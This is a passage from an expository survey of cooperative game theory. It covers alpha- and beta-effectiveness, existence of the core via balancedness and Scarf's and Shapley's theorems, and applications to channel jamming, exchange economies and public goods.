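Thrall and Lucas introduced games in partition function form to represent this dependence. Suppose the grand coalition N gives each of its three players 2. Player 1 would get 3 alone if players 2 and 3 also separated, but only 1 if they stayed together. Whether player 1 blocks (2, 2, 2) therefore depends on what player 1 expects the other two to do, and a complete definition of blocking must specify this expectation.

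Mathur and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that outsiders cooperate to jam a coalition as much as possible, which makes leaving N as unattractive as it can be. A coalition that would still leave, as {1,2} does in their example, would also leave under any milder response. A finding that N is stable is less conclusive, because a coalition that stays for fear of jamming might leave if it expected the others to pursue their own interests.

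*Coalitional Games for Transmitter Cooperation in MIMO Multiple Access Channels* (2012) uses partition form to represent the actual interference between coalitions. In this model the transmitters can divide their total data rate freely, and without coordination costs N always achieves the highest total, but this does not always make N stable. If the receiver decodes each user separately, N is stable when the signals are either very strong or very weak relative to the noise. If it decodes the users in a fixed order and subtracts each signal before decoding the next, N is stable only when the signals are weak.

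## Deriving payoff sets from strategic games

In a strategic game, each player chooses a strategy, and each payoff can depend on everyone's choices. A coalition therefore cannot know its payoffs until it knows what the other players will do. For example, the data rates of a group of transmitters depend on what other transmitters do. To derive V(S) from such a game, a theorist has to decide what payoffs the members of S can count on. Aumann and Peleg's 1960 paper gave two answers, which Peters and Sudhölter (2012), in *Bezalel Peleg*, summarize as what a coalition can attain by itself and what others cannot keep from it.

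In some games the two answers agree because outsiders cannot affect a coalition's payoffs. Suppose that in the three-partner game each player names one other player, and two players who name each other form a pair. If players 1 and 2 do this, player 3 cannot stop them or change their payoffs, so V({1,2}) is the same under any assumption about player 3. The grand coalition has the same payoff set as in version A if the players cannot randomize, and the same as in version B if they can hold a joint lottery.

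### One strategy for all replies, or an answer to each

Aumann starts from a game in which each player has finitely many strategies. A joint strategy of a coalition S can be any lottery over combinations of its members' strategies, so the members can, for example, toss one coin to decide what all of them do. Payoffs are averages over these lotteries.

- S is α-effective for x if it has a joint strategy that gives every member i at least x_i, whatever the outsiders do.
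- S is β-effective for x if, for every joint strategy of the outsiders, it has a joint strategy that gives every member i at least x_i.

Under α-effectiveness, S commits to its strategy first, whereas under β-effectiveness, S can choose its strategy after learning the outsiders' lottery, but not its result. V_α(S) and V_β(S) are the sets of payoff vectors for which S is α-effective and β-effective, respectively.

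Aumann shows with a small example that the two sets can differ. The pair {1,2} has two joint strategies, top and bottom, and player 3 has two strategies, left and right. The payoffs to players 1 and 2 are:

| | Player 3 plays left | Player 3 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| The pair plays top | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| The pair plays bottom | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |

If the pair plays top with probability p and player 3 plays left with probability q, player 1 gets p + q − 1 on average and player 2 gets 1 − p − q. The pair is β-effective for (0, 0), because it can answer any q with p = 1 − q, which gives both members 0. It is not α-effective for (0, 0), because both members get at least 0 only if p + q = 1, and no single p satisfies this for every q.

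Player 3 hurts player 1 by playing right and player 2 by playing left. If players 1 and 2 choose their strategy in advance, each is guaranteed only the payoff from the reply that is worst for that player, even though player 3 cannot make both replies at once. For a fixed p, player 1 is guaranteed p − 1 and player 2 is guaranteed −p. These guarantees add up to −1, so the best equal guarantee is (−1/2, −1/2).

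The sets can also have different shapes. Aumann changes the example by replacing both 1s with 0s. The pair's guarantees under α still add up to −1, so the frontier of V_α({1,2}) contains the straight segment from (−1, 0) to (0, −1). Under β, the pair can again answer q with p = 1 − q. Each member then gets −q(1 − q), which is never below −1/4. The frontier of V_β({1,2}) therefore passes through (−1/4, −1/4), and between (−1, 0) and (0, −1) it is the curve

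√(−x₁) + √(−x₂) = 1.

In a finite game, V_α(S) always has flat faces, while V_β(S) may be curved.

Both definitions lead to superadditive games, but for different reasons. Under α, two disjoint coalitions S and T can each play the strategy that guarantees their payoffs. Under β, the strategy S needs may depend on what T plays, and vice versa. Aumann uses a fixed-point theorem to show that, for any strategy of the remaining players, some pair of strategies secures the payoffs of both coalitions.

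### The same reservation payoffs, but different cores

For a single player i, the reservation payoff b_i is the same under α and β. If the outsiders are treated as one opponent whose only aim is to lower i's payoff, the result is a two-person zero-sum game. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the most i can guarantee by choosing a lottery first then equals the most i can always get by choosing after seeing the opponent's lottery.

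Without lotteries, the payoff a player can guarantee can depend on whether they choose first or second. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 if two coins show the same side and loses 1 if they don't. This player can guarantee only −1 by choosing first, but can always get 1 by answering the other's choice. With lotteries, the most the player can guarantee is an expected payoff of 0 in both cases. The outsiders must also be able to randomize jointly, since holding player i down to b_i may require a lottery they can't carry out independently.

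The grand coalition has no outsiders, so V(N) is also the same under both notions. Individual rationality, group rationality and the set of imputations therefore do not depend on which notion is used. The core of a two-player game does not depend on it either. With three or more players, the two notions can give different payoff sets for coalitions of intermediate size.

The β-core is contained in the α-core. If one joint strategy guarantees S a payoff vector whatever the other players do, S can also use it as its response to each of their joint strategies, so V_α(S) is contained in V_β(S). Any coalition that can block a vector under α can then block it under β with the same alternative. Since V(N) is the same in both cases, every vector in the β-core is also in the α-core.

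Suppose each of three players has two units of a divisible good. A player may keep the first unit or give any part of it to the others, but must divide the second between the other two players. A player's payoff is the amount they end up with. A player acting alone can guarantee only the first unit, so every player's reservation payoff is 1.

Players 1 and 2 have four units between them and can keep all four within the pair. Player 3 must give them one unit in total but chooses how to split it. Under β, the pair sees the split and can adjust its own gifts so that each member gets 2.5. Under α, the pair must fix its gifts in advance, and either member might get nothing from player 3, so the amounts they can guarantee themselves add up to at most 4.

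The three players together have six units. The vector (2, 2, 2) is in the α-core, because no pair can guarantee both its members more than 2. But the β-core is empty. If two players each get less than 2.5, they block by taking 2.5 each. Otherwise two players get at least 2.5 each, which leaves at most 1 for the third. The third player needs at least 1, so the payoffs must be 2.5, 2.5 and 1. The player with 1 and either of the others then block, because under β they can secure 2 and 3 respectively.

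### Why repetition leads to the β-core

Aumann justifies β-effectiveness using repeated play. A list of strategies is a strong equilibrium if no coalition can make all its members better off by deviating while the outsiders keep to their strategies. In a game played once, this means the outsiders do not react to a deviation, but in an infinitely repeated game their strategies can prescribe punishing it in later rounds.

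Aumann evaluates repeated play by the players' long-run average payoffs. He shows that the β-core of a finite game is the set of payoff vectors of the strong equilibria of the infinitely repeated game.

β is the relevant notion because it determines whether the outsiders can deter S from deviating. If S cannot block x under β, the outsiders have a lottery against which no joint strategy of S gives every member more than x does. If they play this lottery in every round after a deviation, S cannot raise all its members' long-run averages above x. If S can block x under β, no punishment deters it. The outsiders' strategies determine which lottery they will play after any sequence of earlier rounds, so S can work out this lottery before each round and respond with a joint strategy that gives every member more than x does.

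In the prisoner's dilemma, a simple case, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 4. In a single round, either player would gain by not cooperating. But (3, 3) is in the core, because each player can guarantee only 1 alone and no outcome gives both more than 3. In the repeated game, if one player stops cooperating and the other then does the same, the first gets 4 once and at most 1 in every later round.

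This result supports the use of punishments in defining the core, but it requires only that the punishers' strategies prescribe the punishment. Strong equilibrium does not require the punishers to gain by carrying it out, and they may lose as much as the deviators.

### Scarf's existence theorem

Scarf (1971), in *On the Existence of a Cooperative Solution*, gave conditions under which the α-core is non-empty. Uyanık (2016), in *Existence and Computation of Equilibria in Games and Economies*, states them as follows:

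- Each player's strategy set is a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex subset of a finite-dimensional space.
- Each player's payoff is a continuous and quasi-concave function of all the players' strategies.

Quasi-concavity means that if a player gets at least c at two strategy profiles, the player also gets at least c at every profile on the line between them. This is a strong requirement because everyone's strategy changes along the line, not only that player's own. Matching pennies with lotteries does not satisfy it. The player who wins when the coins match gets 1 if both show heads or both show tails, but 0 at the midpoint, where both players choose heads and tails with equal probability.

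The case of three players and their pairs shows how the assumptions work. Suppose {1,2} can guarantee its members their payoffs in x by playing (a₁, a₂), {1,3} can do so by playing (b₁, b₃), and {2,3} by playing (c₂, c₃). Let each player use the average of their two strategies:

z = ((a₁ + b₁)/2, (a₂ + c₂)/2, (b₃ + c₃)/2).

The profile z is halfway between (a₁, a₂, c₃) and (b₁, c₂, b₃). Player 1 gets at least x₁ at the first profile, because {1,2} guarantees it against every strategy of player 3, including c₃. Player 1 also gets at least x₁ at the second, because {1,3} guarantees it against c₂. By quasi-concavity, player 1 gets at least x₁ at z. The same argument works for players 2 and 3, so the grand coalition can achieve x.

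In version A of the three-partner game, each pair can give both its members a payoff of 2, but the grand coalition cannot achieve (2, 2, 2). Scarf's assumptions rule this out, but version A does not meet them because the players choose from a finite list of partners, which is not a convex set.

The argument also depends on α-effectiveness, because it uses the same (a₁, a₂) against c₃ when checking player 1's payoff and against b₃ when checking player 2's. Under β-effectiveness, players 1 and 2 might need a different joint strategy against each. The theorem does not extend to the β-core. The game with gifts has convex strategy sets and linear payoffs, so it meets Scarf's assumptions, but its β-core is empty.

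Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis (2025), in *Non-emptiness of the alpha-core*, credit Scarf with showing that games with empty β-cores are easy to construct. Utsumi, in *A β-core of Incomplete Information Games*, writes that the general existence of the β-core remained unknown for nearly forty years, and describes two results from the late 1990s that add stronger assumptions. For games without transfers, Nakayama assumes that the outsiders have a "dominant punishing strategy" against each coalition. For games with transfers, Zhao assumes "strong separability", which means that the outsiders' action that best punishes a coalition as a whole also best punishes each of its members. In both cases, the β-core is non-empty and equals the α-core.

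A common punishment removes the difference between α and β because the coalition does not have to guard against different threats to different members. Aumann's matrix has none, because left is worse for player 2 and right is worse for player 1. In the game with gifts, player 3 likewise has to choose which member of the pair to leave without a gift.

### Jamming a shared channel

With transferable utility, only a coalition's total payoff matters. Chakrabarti, Gilles and Mallozzi (2024), in *A Generalised λ-Core Concept for Normal Form Games*, write the two values as

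v_α(S) = max over a_S of min over a_T of the total payoff to S, and

v_β(S) = min over a_T of max over a_S of the total payoff to S,

where T is the set of outsiders and a_S and a_T are the two groups' joint strategies. In a finite game with joint lotteries, the minimax theorem makes these values equal, because S and T are in effect playing a two-person zero-sum game over one number. In Aumann's matrix, the total is always 0, so both values are 0. The difference between α and β in that game arises only because the members cannot compensate each other.

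*A Game-theoretic Look at the Gaussian Multiaccess Channel* applies this pessimistic approach to a problem in communications engineering, in which several users send data to one receiver over a shared channel. Coalitions of users can threaten to jam the channel to argue for a larger share of the data rate. Saad and colleagues describe the resulting TU game, in which v(S) is the highest total rate S can achieve while all the outsiders cooperate to jam its transmissions.

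Without jamming, users with total power P can send at a total rate of at most

C(P) = ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²),

where σ² is the noise power. The channel's capacity region consists of the rate vectors that give no coalition more than this limit. Saad and colleagues report that every vector in this region whose rates add up to the limit for N is in the core.

The outsiders T can receive at most C(P_T), so S receives at least C(P_N) − C(P_T). This difference equals ½ log₂(1 + P_S/(σ² + P_T)), the rate S would get if the outsiders' signals acted as noise. By jamming S, the outsiders can hold it to this rate or less, so S cannot gain by leaving.

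For example, suppose the noise power is 1, user 1 has a power of 3 and user 2 has a power of 12. Together they can send at a rate of 2. If jamming adds to the noise, then alone user 1 can get about 0.15 and user 2 can get 1. The core contains every division of 2 that gives them at least these amounts. If each user instead expected the other to fall silent, user 1 could claim 1 and user 2 about 1.85. These claims add up to more than 2, so the core would be empty.

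The core under jamming is large, so it leaves many ways to share the rate. *A Game-theoretic Look at the Gaussian Multiaccess Channel* therefore adds fairness axioms, proves that exactly one allocation satisfies them, and shows that this allocation is in the core.

### How hostile should a coalition expect outsiders to be?

The worst reply may not be physically possible. Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis consider three people who each own one unit of a good. Each person's payoff is their own consumption minus the larger of the other two people's consumption. At the allocation (0, 1.5, 1.5), person 1 gets −1.5. Suppose person 1 leaves and consumes their own unit. One version of the α-core allows the other two to respond by consuming 3 units each, although they have only 2 between them. Person 1 would then get −2, so they would not leave. If the other two can consume at most 2 units each, person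 1 gets at least −1 by leaving and therefore blocks the allocation.

This limit of 2 is the most an outsider could obtain in any coalition smaller than N. Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis prove that an α-core with such limits is non-empty under general conditions. Yannelis had earlier required the outsiders' replies to be jointly feasible for them, which makes blocking even easier. With that stricter limit, the core can be empty in an exchange economy with only three people.

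A feasible punishment can harm the punisher too much to be expected. For example, a user who spends all their power on jamming sends no data. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* raises this objection to α-style definitions and proposes that a deviation should only have to succeed against credible replies, which leave the outsiders no worse off than before the deviation. This excludes punishments that hurt the punishers, but an outsider who has already lost from the deviation may have no credible reply.

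The γ-core, which Chakrabarti and colleagues trace to Chander and Tulkens, assumes instead that each outsider acts alone and chooses its own best strategy. *The w-value* (2025) applies it to pollution control. If some countries leave an agreement, each of the others chooses the pollution level that maximizes its own welfare, given what everyone else does, rather than polluting as much as possible to punish those that left. In the δ-core, the outsiders stay together and maximize their total payoff.

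The λ-core goes further by letting the deviating coalition commit to a strategy before the outsiders respond. Chakrabarti and colleagues give an example that one can read as competition between two firms. They choose outputs a₁ and a₂ between 0 and 1 and earn

(1 − a₁ − 2a₂)a₁ and (1 − 2a₁ − a₂)a₂.

Together the two firms can earn at most 1/4, when one produces 1/2 and the other nothing. Under α, each firm can guarantee itself only 0, because its rival can produce 1/2 and leave it no profitable output. The core therefore contains every division of 1/4 with no negative shares. But if firm 1 can commit first to producing 1/2, firm 2's best reply is to produce nothing, and firm 1 earns the whole 1/4. The λ-core is empty because each firm can claim the whole 1/4 by moving first, even though they cannot both do so.

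Chakrabarti and colleagues also recall that if the outsiders always have exactly one equilibrium reply to each strategy of the coalition, the λ-core is contained in the γ-core, the γ-core in the β-core, and the β-core in the α-core. In such games, an allocation in the λ-core is therefore stable under all four assumptions.

In *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) let a coalition assign probabilities to the ways in which the outsiders might group themselves and calculate its expected value, instead of assuming a single reply. Certainty that the outsiders will all stay single gives the γ-core, and certainty that they will form one group gives the δ-core. For symmetric games in which a coalition benefits when outsiders merge, they prove that the core is non-empty if coalitions come to consider such mergers sufficiently unlikely as the number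 of players grows. They justify this assumption by the difficulty of coordinating many outsiders. But the beliefs do not have to be correct, so a coalition may stay in N only because it underestimates how well the outsiders would cooperate after it left.

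## When the core is non-empty: balanced games and Scarf's theorem

The core may be empty no matter how a theorist derives the payoff sets. It is empty in version A of the three-partner game but not in versions B, C and D, and each version needed its own argument. In the 1960s, game theorists found a general condition on the payoff sets that guarantees a non-empty core. The condition compares what the grand coalition can achieve with what the players could achieve by dividing their time among several coalitions.

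### Dividing time among coalitions

Suppose each player has one unit of time. A coalition S operates for a fraction λ_S of that unit, and all its members contribute that much time to it. The players use up their time exactly if, for every player i,

the sum of λ_S over the coalitions S that contain i is 1.

A family of coalitions is balanced if there are non-negative weights λ_S such that, for each player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player sum to 1. Bludov and Musin follow Danilov in interpreting these weights in terms of time.

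The three pairs {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,1} form a balanced family with weights of 1/2, because each player can spend half their time with each partner. The family {1,2}, {1,3} is not balanced, because players 2 and 3 each belong to only one pair. Both pairs would have to operate full-time, but player 1 cannot be in both full-time.

Every partition is balanced, with a weight of 1 for each coalition, so Shapley describes balanced families as generalized partitions. His four-player example is the family {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} and {2,3,4}. Player 1 spends a third of the time with each of the other players, who spend their remaining two thirds together in {2,3,4}.

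The weights balance each player's time budget, but there may be no timetable to match, as with the three workers in Zhao's example.

Balanced families also have a geometric description. For three players, the corners of a triangle represent the single players, the midpoint of each side represents the pair at its ends, and the centre of the triangle represents the grand coalition. A family is balanced exactly when the centre is a weighted average of the family's points. The three pairs together are balanced because their midpoints form a smaller triangle around the centre, but two pairs alone are not, because the segment between their midpoints misses the centre.

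A balanced family is minimal if no smaller family within it is balanced. Shapley notes that a minimal family has at most n members and only one possible set of weights. With three players, the minimal families are the partitions and the family of three pairs.

### The theorem for transferable utility

Bondareva, in work published in 1962 and 1963, and Shapley (1967), in *On balanced sets and cores*, showed exactly which TU games have a core vector. Under their condition, now called the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, a TU game has at least one core vector precisely when

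the sum of λ_S v(S) over the coalitions S in the family is at most v(N)

for every balanced family and all its balancing weights. If a coalition that operates for half the time produces half its value, the left side is what the players could produce by dividing their time among these coalitions.

One direction is easy to prove. Let x be a core vector, so that each coalition S receives at least v(S). If we multiply each coalition's total payoff by λ_S and add the results, each player's payoff counts with weights that sum to 1, so the sum is x₁ + … + x_n, which equals v(N). The sum of the λ_S v(S) therefore can't exceed v(N).

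Bondareva proved the other direction using linear programming. The core is non-empty exactly when v(N) is at least the smallest total payoff that can give every coalition smaller than N at least its value. By the duality theorem of linear programming, this smallest total equals the largest value of the sum of λ_S v(S) over all balancing weights for these coalitions. So if v(N) passes the test for every balanced family, the core is non-empty.

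The family of three pairs explains two earlier results. In the three-partner game with transfers, the three pairs would together produce 7.5 if each worked half the time. This is more than the grand coalition's 6 in versions A and B, so the core would be empty. In the majority game of Saad and colleagues, the pairs working half the time produce exactly what the grand coalition has, so the core is a single point.

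*On the Nonemptiness of the Core* (2026) gives a new proof of Scarf's theorem, deriving it from the fundamental theorem of asset pricing, a result in finance that connects the absence of riskless profits with the existence of consistent prices.

### Balanced games without transfers

In an NTU game, there are no totals to multiply by the weights and add. Scarf's condition instead concerns payoff vectors that are feasible for several coalitions at once. Take a balanced family and a payoff vector x such that every coalition in the family can secure its own members' part of x. The game is balanced if the grand coalition can then always achieve x. In terms of the cylinders U(S), the condition is

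⋂ U(S) ⊆ V(N) for every balanced family, where the intersection runs over the coalitions in the family.

When the family is a partition, this is the cohesiveness condition, under which N can achieve whatever the parts can achieve separately. Balancedness extends it to families of overlapping coalitions. The weights determine which families are balanced but do not multiply any payoffs, so rescaling a player's payoffs does not affect the condition.

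For TU games, the new condition is equivalent to the Bondareva–Shapley condition. If each S in a balanced family can secure its part of x, its members' payoffs add up to at most v(S). Multiplying these inequalities by the weights λ_S and adding them shows that the total of x is at most the sum of the λ_S v(S). If this sum is at most v(N), the grand coalition can achieve x. Conversely, for any minimal balanced family, some vector x gives each coalition S in the family exactly v(S). The total of x then equals the sum of the λ_S v(S), so N can achieve x only if the Bondareva–Shapley inequality holds.

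Scarf proved in *The Core of an N Person Game*, published in 1967, that every balanced NTU game has a non-empty core.

In the three-partner game, superadditivity ensures that the balancedness condition holds for partitions, so we only need to test the family of three pairs. The pair {1,2} can secure its part of x if x₁ ≤ 3 and x₂ ≤ 2. The pair {2,3} requires x₂ ≤ 3 and x₃ ≤ 2, and {3,1} requires x₃ ≤ 3 and x₁ ≤ 2. All six inequalities hold exactly when no player gets more than 2. The game is therefore balanced if and only if the grand coalition can achieve (2, 2, 2).

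In version B, an equal lottery over the three plans gives all three players 2, and in version C the joint plan gives everyone more. Both games are therefore balanced, so by Scarf's theorem each has a core vector. In version A, no plan gives all three players 2, so the game is not balanced. Version D is not balanced either, but its core is non-empty, so balancedness is sufficient but not necessary for a non-empty core.

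### A proof by covering a simplex

Shapley's proof turns the search for a core vector into a question about how closed sets cover a triangle or, for more than three players, a higher-dimensional simplex. Shapley first finds many vectors that no coalition blocks, then shows that the grand coalition can achieve one of them.

We subtract the reservation payoffs so that each player can get exactly 0 alone. We then choose a number M large enough that whenever a coalition gives every member at least 0, it gives each of them less than M. Such an M exists because the individually rational part of each payoff set is bounded. As starting points, we use the points a whose entries are all at most 0 and add up to −nM. For three players, these form a triangle with corners (−3M, 0, 0), (0, −3M, 0) and (0, 0, −3M).

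From each starting point a, we raise every player's payoff at the same rate for as long as some coalition can secure its members' part of the payoff vector. We call the last such point p(a). No coalition blocks p(a). If a coalition could make all its members strictly better off, it could also secure their part of a slightly higher point, so p(a) would not be the last.

For each coalition S, let C_S be the set of starting points a for which S can secure its part of p(a). Each C_S is closed, because V(S) is closed and p(a) varies continuously with a. Together these sets cover the simplex, because for every a at least one coalition can secure its part of p(a).

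On the boundary of the simplex, meaning a side or corner of the triangle, only the players in some smaller group T start with negative payoffs, and everyone else starts at 0. Their starting payoffs add up to −nM, and T has fewer than n members, so at least one member starts below −M. This player can get 0 alone, so the climb raises every payoff by more than M. Players outside T therefore end above M.

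Now suppose S can secure its part of p(a). Every member of S gets at least 0 there, because anyone who got less would block alone. By the choice of M, every member therefore gets less than M. So S lies inside T, and each point on this part of the boundary belongs only to sets C_S with S inside T.

This is the situation that Shapley's covering theorem describes. It is known as the KKMS theorem, after Knaster, Kuratowski, Mazurkiewicz and Shapley:

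*Suppose a simplex has a corner for each player, and a closed set C_S for each coalition S. If, for every coalition T, the sets C_S with S ⊆ T cover the face whose corners belong to T, then there is a balanced family whose sets C_S all have a point in common.*

Let a be such a common point. Every coalition in the balanced family can secure its part of p(a). Since the game is balanced, the grand coalition can achieve p(a), and since no coalition blocks it, p(a) is in the core. Adding the reservation payoffs back gives a core vector of the original game.

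At the centre of the triangle, the three players of the three-partner game start equal. In versions A and B, the climb ends at (2, 2, 2) in the original payoffs, the highest point at which each pair can still secure its part. The sets of all three pairs therefore meet at the centre. In version B, the grand coalition can also achieve this vector, so it is a core vector. In version A it cannot, and the proof fails at this step. In version C, the climb continues to (2.5, 2.5, 2.5), where only the grand coalition can secure its part. The family consisting of N alone is balanced, so this is also a core vector.

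### Finding the balanced family

The first three names in KKMS come from an earlier theorem from the 1920s, which has one set for each player rather than one for each coalition. The only balanced family of single-player coalitions contains all of them, so all n sets have a common point.

Shapley proves his generalization by dividing the simplex into small cells. He labels each corner of a cell with a coalition S whose set C_S contains that corner, choosing S so that the labels respect the boundary condition. He shows that the labels of at least one cell form a balanced family. As the cells shrink, such cells close in on a point that belongs to C_S for every coalition S in one balanced family.

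To find a cell with balanced labels, he follows a path from a corner of the simplex. The path moves between cells through shared faces whose labels are nearly balanced, meaning that the weights sum to 1 for every player except possibly one, whose weights may sum to less. Each cell on the path has one such face where the path enters and one where it leaves, so the path can't branch or return to a cell. Because there are finitely many cells, the path must end, and it can do so only at a cell with balanced labels.

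Shapley first has to slightly shift the points that represent the coalitions, to avoid coincidences and ensure that each cell has exactly two such faces. One of his lemmas about this step was false, and in a 1973 correction he replaced it with a more complicated one that left the rest of the proof intact.

### Pivoting, fixed points and duality

Scarf's original proof also follows a path. It first approximates the game by one in which each payoff set comes from a finite list of payoff vectors. The algorithm uses two tables, one showing who belongs to each coalition and the other showing what each member would get. It exchanges one column at a time, much as the simplex method does in linear programming, until the selected columns give a balanced collection of coalitions and a payoff vector that no coalition can block. As the approximations become finer, a limit of these vectors is in the core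 of the original game.

Such a path can be very long. *Stable Hypergraph Matching in Unimodular Hypergraphs* (2025) notes that Scarf's algorithm does not run in polynomial time in general. *Reducibility Among Fractional Stability Problems* (2009) proves that finding a core vector of a balanced NTU game is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems in which following a path guarantees a solution, though the path may be exponentially long. A PPAD-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class, including finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. Martínez Mori and Toriello point out that Scarf's and Shapley's proofs both require taking a limit in the general case, so they regard the theorem as one about existence "for all practical purposes".

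Shapley and Vohra (1991), in *On Kakutani's fixed point theorem, the K-K-M-S theorem and the core*, give a shorter proof based on Kakutani's theorem, which economists use to show that markets have equilibrium prices. Instead of prices, they adjust the proportions in which the players share payoff. For any set of proportions, they raise the payoffs in those proportions to the last point at which some coalition can still secure its members' payoffs. They then take a weighted average of the points that represent the coalitions able to do so. If player i's coordinate in this average is above 1/n, these coalitions require too much of player i's time relative to the others'.

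In response, the proof raises player i's share of the payoff, which makes the coalitions that include player i harder to satisfy. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that for some proportions and some average, no further adjustment occurs. Shapley and Vohra show that every coordinate of the average must then equal 1/n, so the coalitions form a balanced family. The rest of the proof is the same as before.

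A more recent proof, in *Linear Duality and Its Nonlinear Extension via Topological Covering Theorems*, brings Scarf's theorem together with the linear programming behind Bondareva's proof. In the TU case, take a payoff vector with the smallest total that gives every coalition at least its value. Duality also provides balancing weights, and every coalition with a positive weight receives exactly v(S) at this vector. The new theorem replaces the fixed number v(S) by a continuous function r_S, so that the condition for S becomes

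the sum of x_i over the members i of S is at least r_S,

where r_S may depend on the differences between the players' payoffs. This lets the boundary of U(S) curve or have corners.

The paper shows that if there is a limit on how fast the functions r_S can grow, some vector x satisfies all these conditions, and the conditions that hold with equality include those of a balanced family. No coalition then blocks x, and every coalition in the balanced family can secure its part of x. If the game is balanced, x is in the core. The theorem also covers linear duality, but its proof uses a covering theorem and so still depends on topology.

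### Why exchange economies are balanced

Scarf's theorem is useful because whole classes of games are balanced. One such class comes from exchange economies, in which each trader starts with a bundle of goods and a coalition can redistribute its members' bundles in any way. Shapley assumes that the sets of possible bundles are closed, bounded and convex, and that utilities are continuous and quasi-concave. Quasi-concavity means that if several bundles are each worth at least c to a trader, any weighted average of them is also worth at least c.

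To show that the game is balanced, take a balanced family with weights λ_S and a payoff vector x that is feasible for every coalition in it. For each coalition S in the family, choose a redistribution that gives every member i a bundle worth at least x_i. Then give each trader i the average of their bundles from the coalitions they belong to, weighted by λ_S. The weights of those coalitions sum to 1, so by quasi-concavity the average is worth at least x_i.

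We still have to check that the traders own enough goods to provide the averaged bundles. Within each coalition S, the members' bundles add up to what they owned at the start. When we multiply these totals by λ_S and add over all coalitions, each trader's initial bundle is counted with weights that sum to 1. The averaged bundles therefore add up to exactly what the traders own together, so the grand coalition can achieve x.

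Suppose, for example, trader 1 owns 4 apples, trader 2 owns 4 bananas and trader 3 owns 4 cherries, and each pair would share its fruit equally. Trader 1 would have 2 apples and 2 bananas with trader 2, or 2 apples and 2 cherries with trader 3. The average of these two bundles is 2 apples, 1 banana and 1 cherry. The other two traders likewise get 2 of their own fruit and 1 of each of the others. Together, the three average bundles use exactly 4 of each fruit, and nobody is worse off than in the worse of their two partnerships.

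Shapley's version also allows production, and its proof averages the traders' production plans with the same weights. The proof uses utilities only to rank each trader's bundles, and it does not require the sets V(S) to be convex. The proof of Scarf's theorem on the α-core averages strategies in the same way.

The averaging argument does not apply to goods that cannot be divided. In the housing market, for example, a trader can't move into half of one house and half of another, but the top trading cycles algorithm still finds a core allocation.

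*On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges* (2025) shows that a game in which agents exchange data is balanced and therefore has a non-empty core. When payoffs are concave and costs convex, it also uses Scarf's method to construct exchanges that are stable up to an arbitrarily small error.

### Pooling resources for public goods

Averaging also works in Martínez Mori and Toriello's linear production games, where players pool resources to produce goods that all of them use, as bus riders do with their fares. Each player contributes a fixed bundle of resources, and a coalition can choose any production plan that its members' combined resources allow. A player's payoff is the total value of the goods produced, where each unit of a good is worth a fixed amount to that player.

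Martínez Mori and Toriello prove that the game is balanced if no plan open to any coalition has a negative value for any player. In particular, the core is non-empty if nobody attaches a negative value to any good.

The proof again takes a plan for each coalition in a balanced family and combines the plans using the weights λ_S. The combined plan needs no more resources than the players have together, by the same count as for the traders' goods. Unlike in an exchange economy, everyone uses the goods, so player i also benefits from the plans of coalitions that do not include i. The plans of coalitions that include i contribute at least x_i on average, and the other plans contribute at least zero because no plan has a negative value for i.

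In the bus example, suppose each dollar spent on line A is worth 1 to every rider, and each dollar spent on line B is worth 2 to riders 2 and 3 and nothing to rider 1. If the agency spends *a* of its 3 dollars on line A and the rest on line B, rider 1 gets *a*, and riders 2 and 3 get 6 − *a* each. Rider 1 can get 1 alone, and riders 2 and 3 can get 4 each by spending their 2 dollars on line B. The plan is therefore in the core if *a* is between 1 and 2, which means each line gets at least 1 dollar.

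If some players dislike a good, the core may be empty. Martínez Mori and Toriello give an example with two goods and three players, each of whom has one unit of a resource that can make one unit of either good. Players 1 and 2 value the first good at 2/3 per unit and the second at 1/3. Player 3 also values the second good at 1/3 but loses 2/3 for each unit of the first.

Players 1 and 2 can get 4/3 each by making two units of the first good. To prevent them from leaving, the grand coalition must give at least one of them 4/3, which requires at least one unit of the first good. That leaves at most two units of the second good, so player 3 gets at most 0. But player 3 can get 1/3 alone by making one unit of the second good, so the core is empty.

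This example depends on what player 3 expects after leaving. The payoff of 1/3 includes only the good that player 3 makes, although players 1 and 2 could still make the first good and player 3 might be unable to avoid its effects. Ignoring outsiders' production is cautious if no good has a negative value, since the worst outsiders can do is produce nothing, but it is optimistic if they could produce a harmful good.

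Even when the core is certain to be non-empty, it may be hard to tell whether a given proposal is in it. Martínez Mori and Toriello prove that this problem is co-NP-complete, even with a single resource and no negative values. One blocking coalition and its plan are enough to show that a proposal is unstable, but there may be no comparably short proof that a proposal is stable. A public agency can therefore know that some plan would satisfy every group but be unable to confirm that its own plan does.

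### The fractional core

The covering proof uses balancedness only in its last step. The earlier steps produce a payoff vector that no coalition blocks and that every coalition in some balanced family can secure for its members. Bludov and Musin call the set of all such vectors the fractional core, and mention related ideas by Danilov and by Biró and Fleiner. Every NTU game therefore has a non-empty fractional core.

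The fractional core always contains the core, because the grand coalition N by itself is a balanced family. In a balanced game the two are equal, since N can achieve any vector that a balanced family supports.

In version A of the three-partner game, superadditivity makes any vector supported by a partition feasible for N. Some coalition must block each such vector, because otherwise it would be in the core, which is empty. That leaves the family of three pairs, which can support only vectors that give each player at most 2. If player 2 got less than 2, {1,2} would block, because player 1 gets at most 2 and could get 3. The same argument with the roles rotated shows that players 1 and 3 must also get 2. No coalition blocks (2, 2, 2), so the fractional core is {(2, 2, 2)}.

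A player who spends half their time with each partner would get 3 in one partnership and 2 in the other. In the fractional core, the player's payoff is only 2, because every active coalition must be able to secure the payoff vector. Weber, Makarov and Savvateev use the same idea to study federal structures, in which a region can belong to several unions, with participation weights that sum to 1. A group of regions threatens to secede if it can give each member more than that region gets in at least one of its current unions. In version A, {1,2} poses no such threat, because player 2 already gets at least 2 in each partnership and could get no more than 2 with player 1. Weber, Makarov and Savvateev prove that stable federal structures exist, using Danilov's variant of Scarf's theorem.

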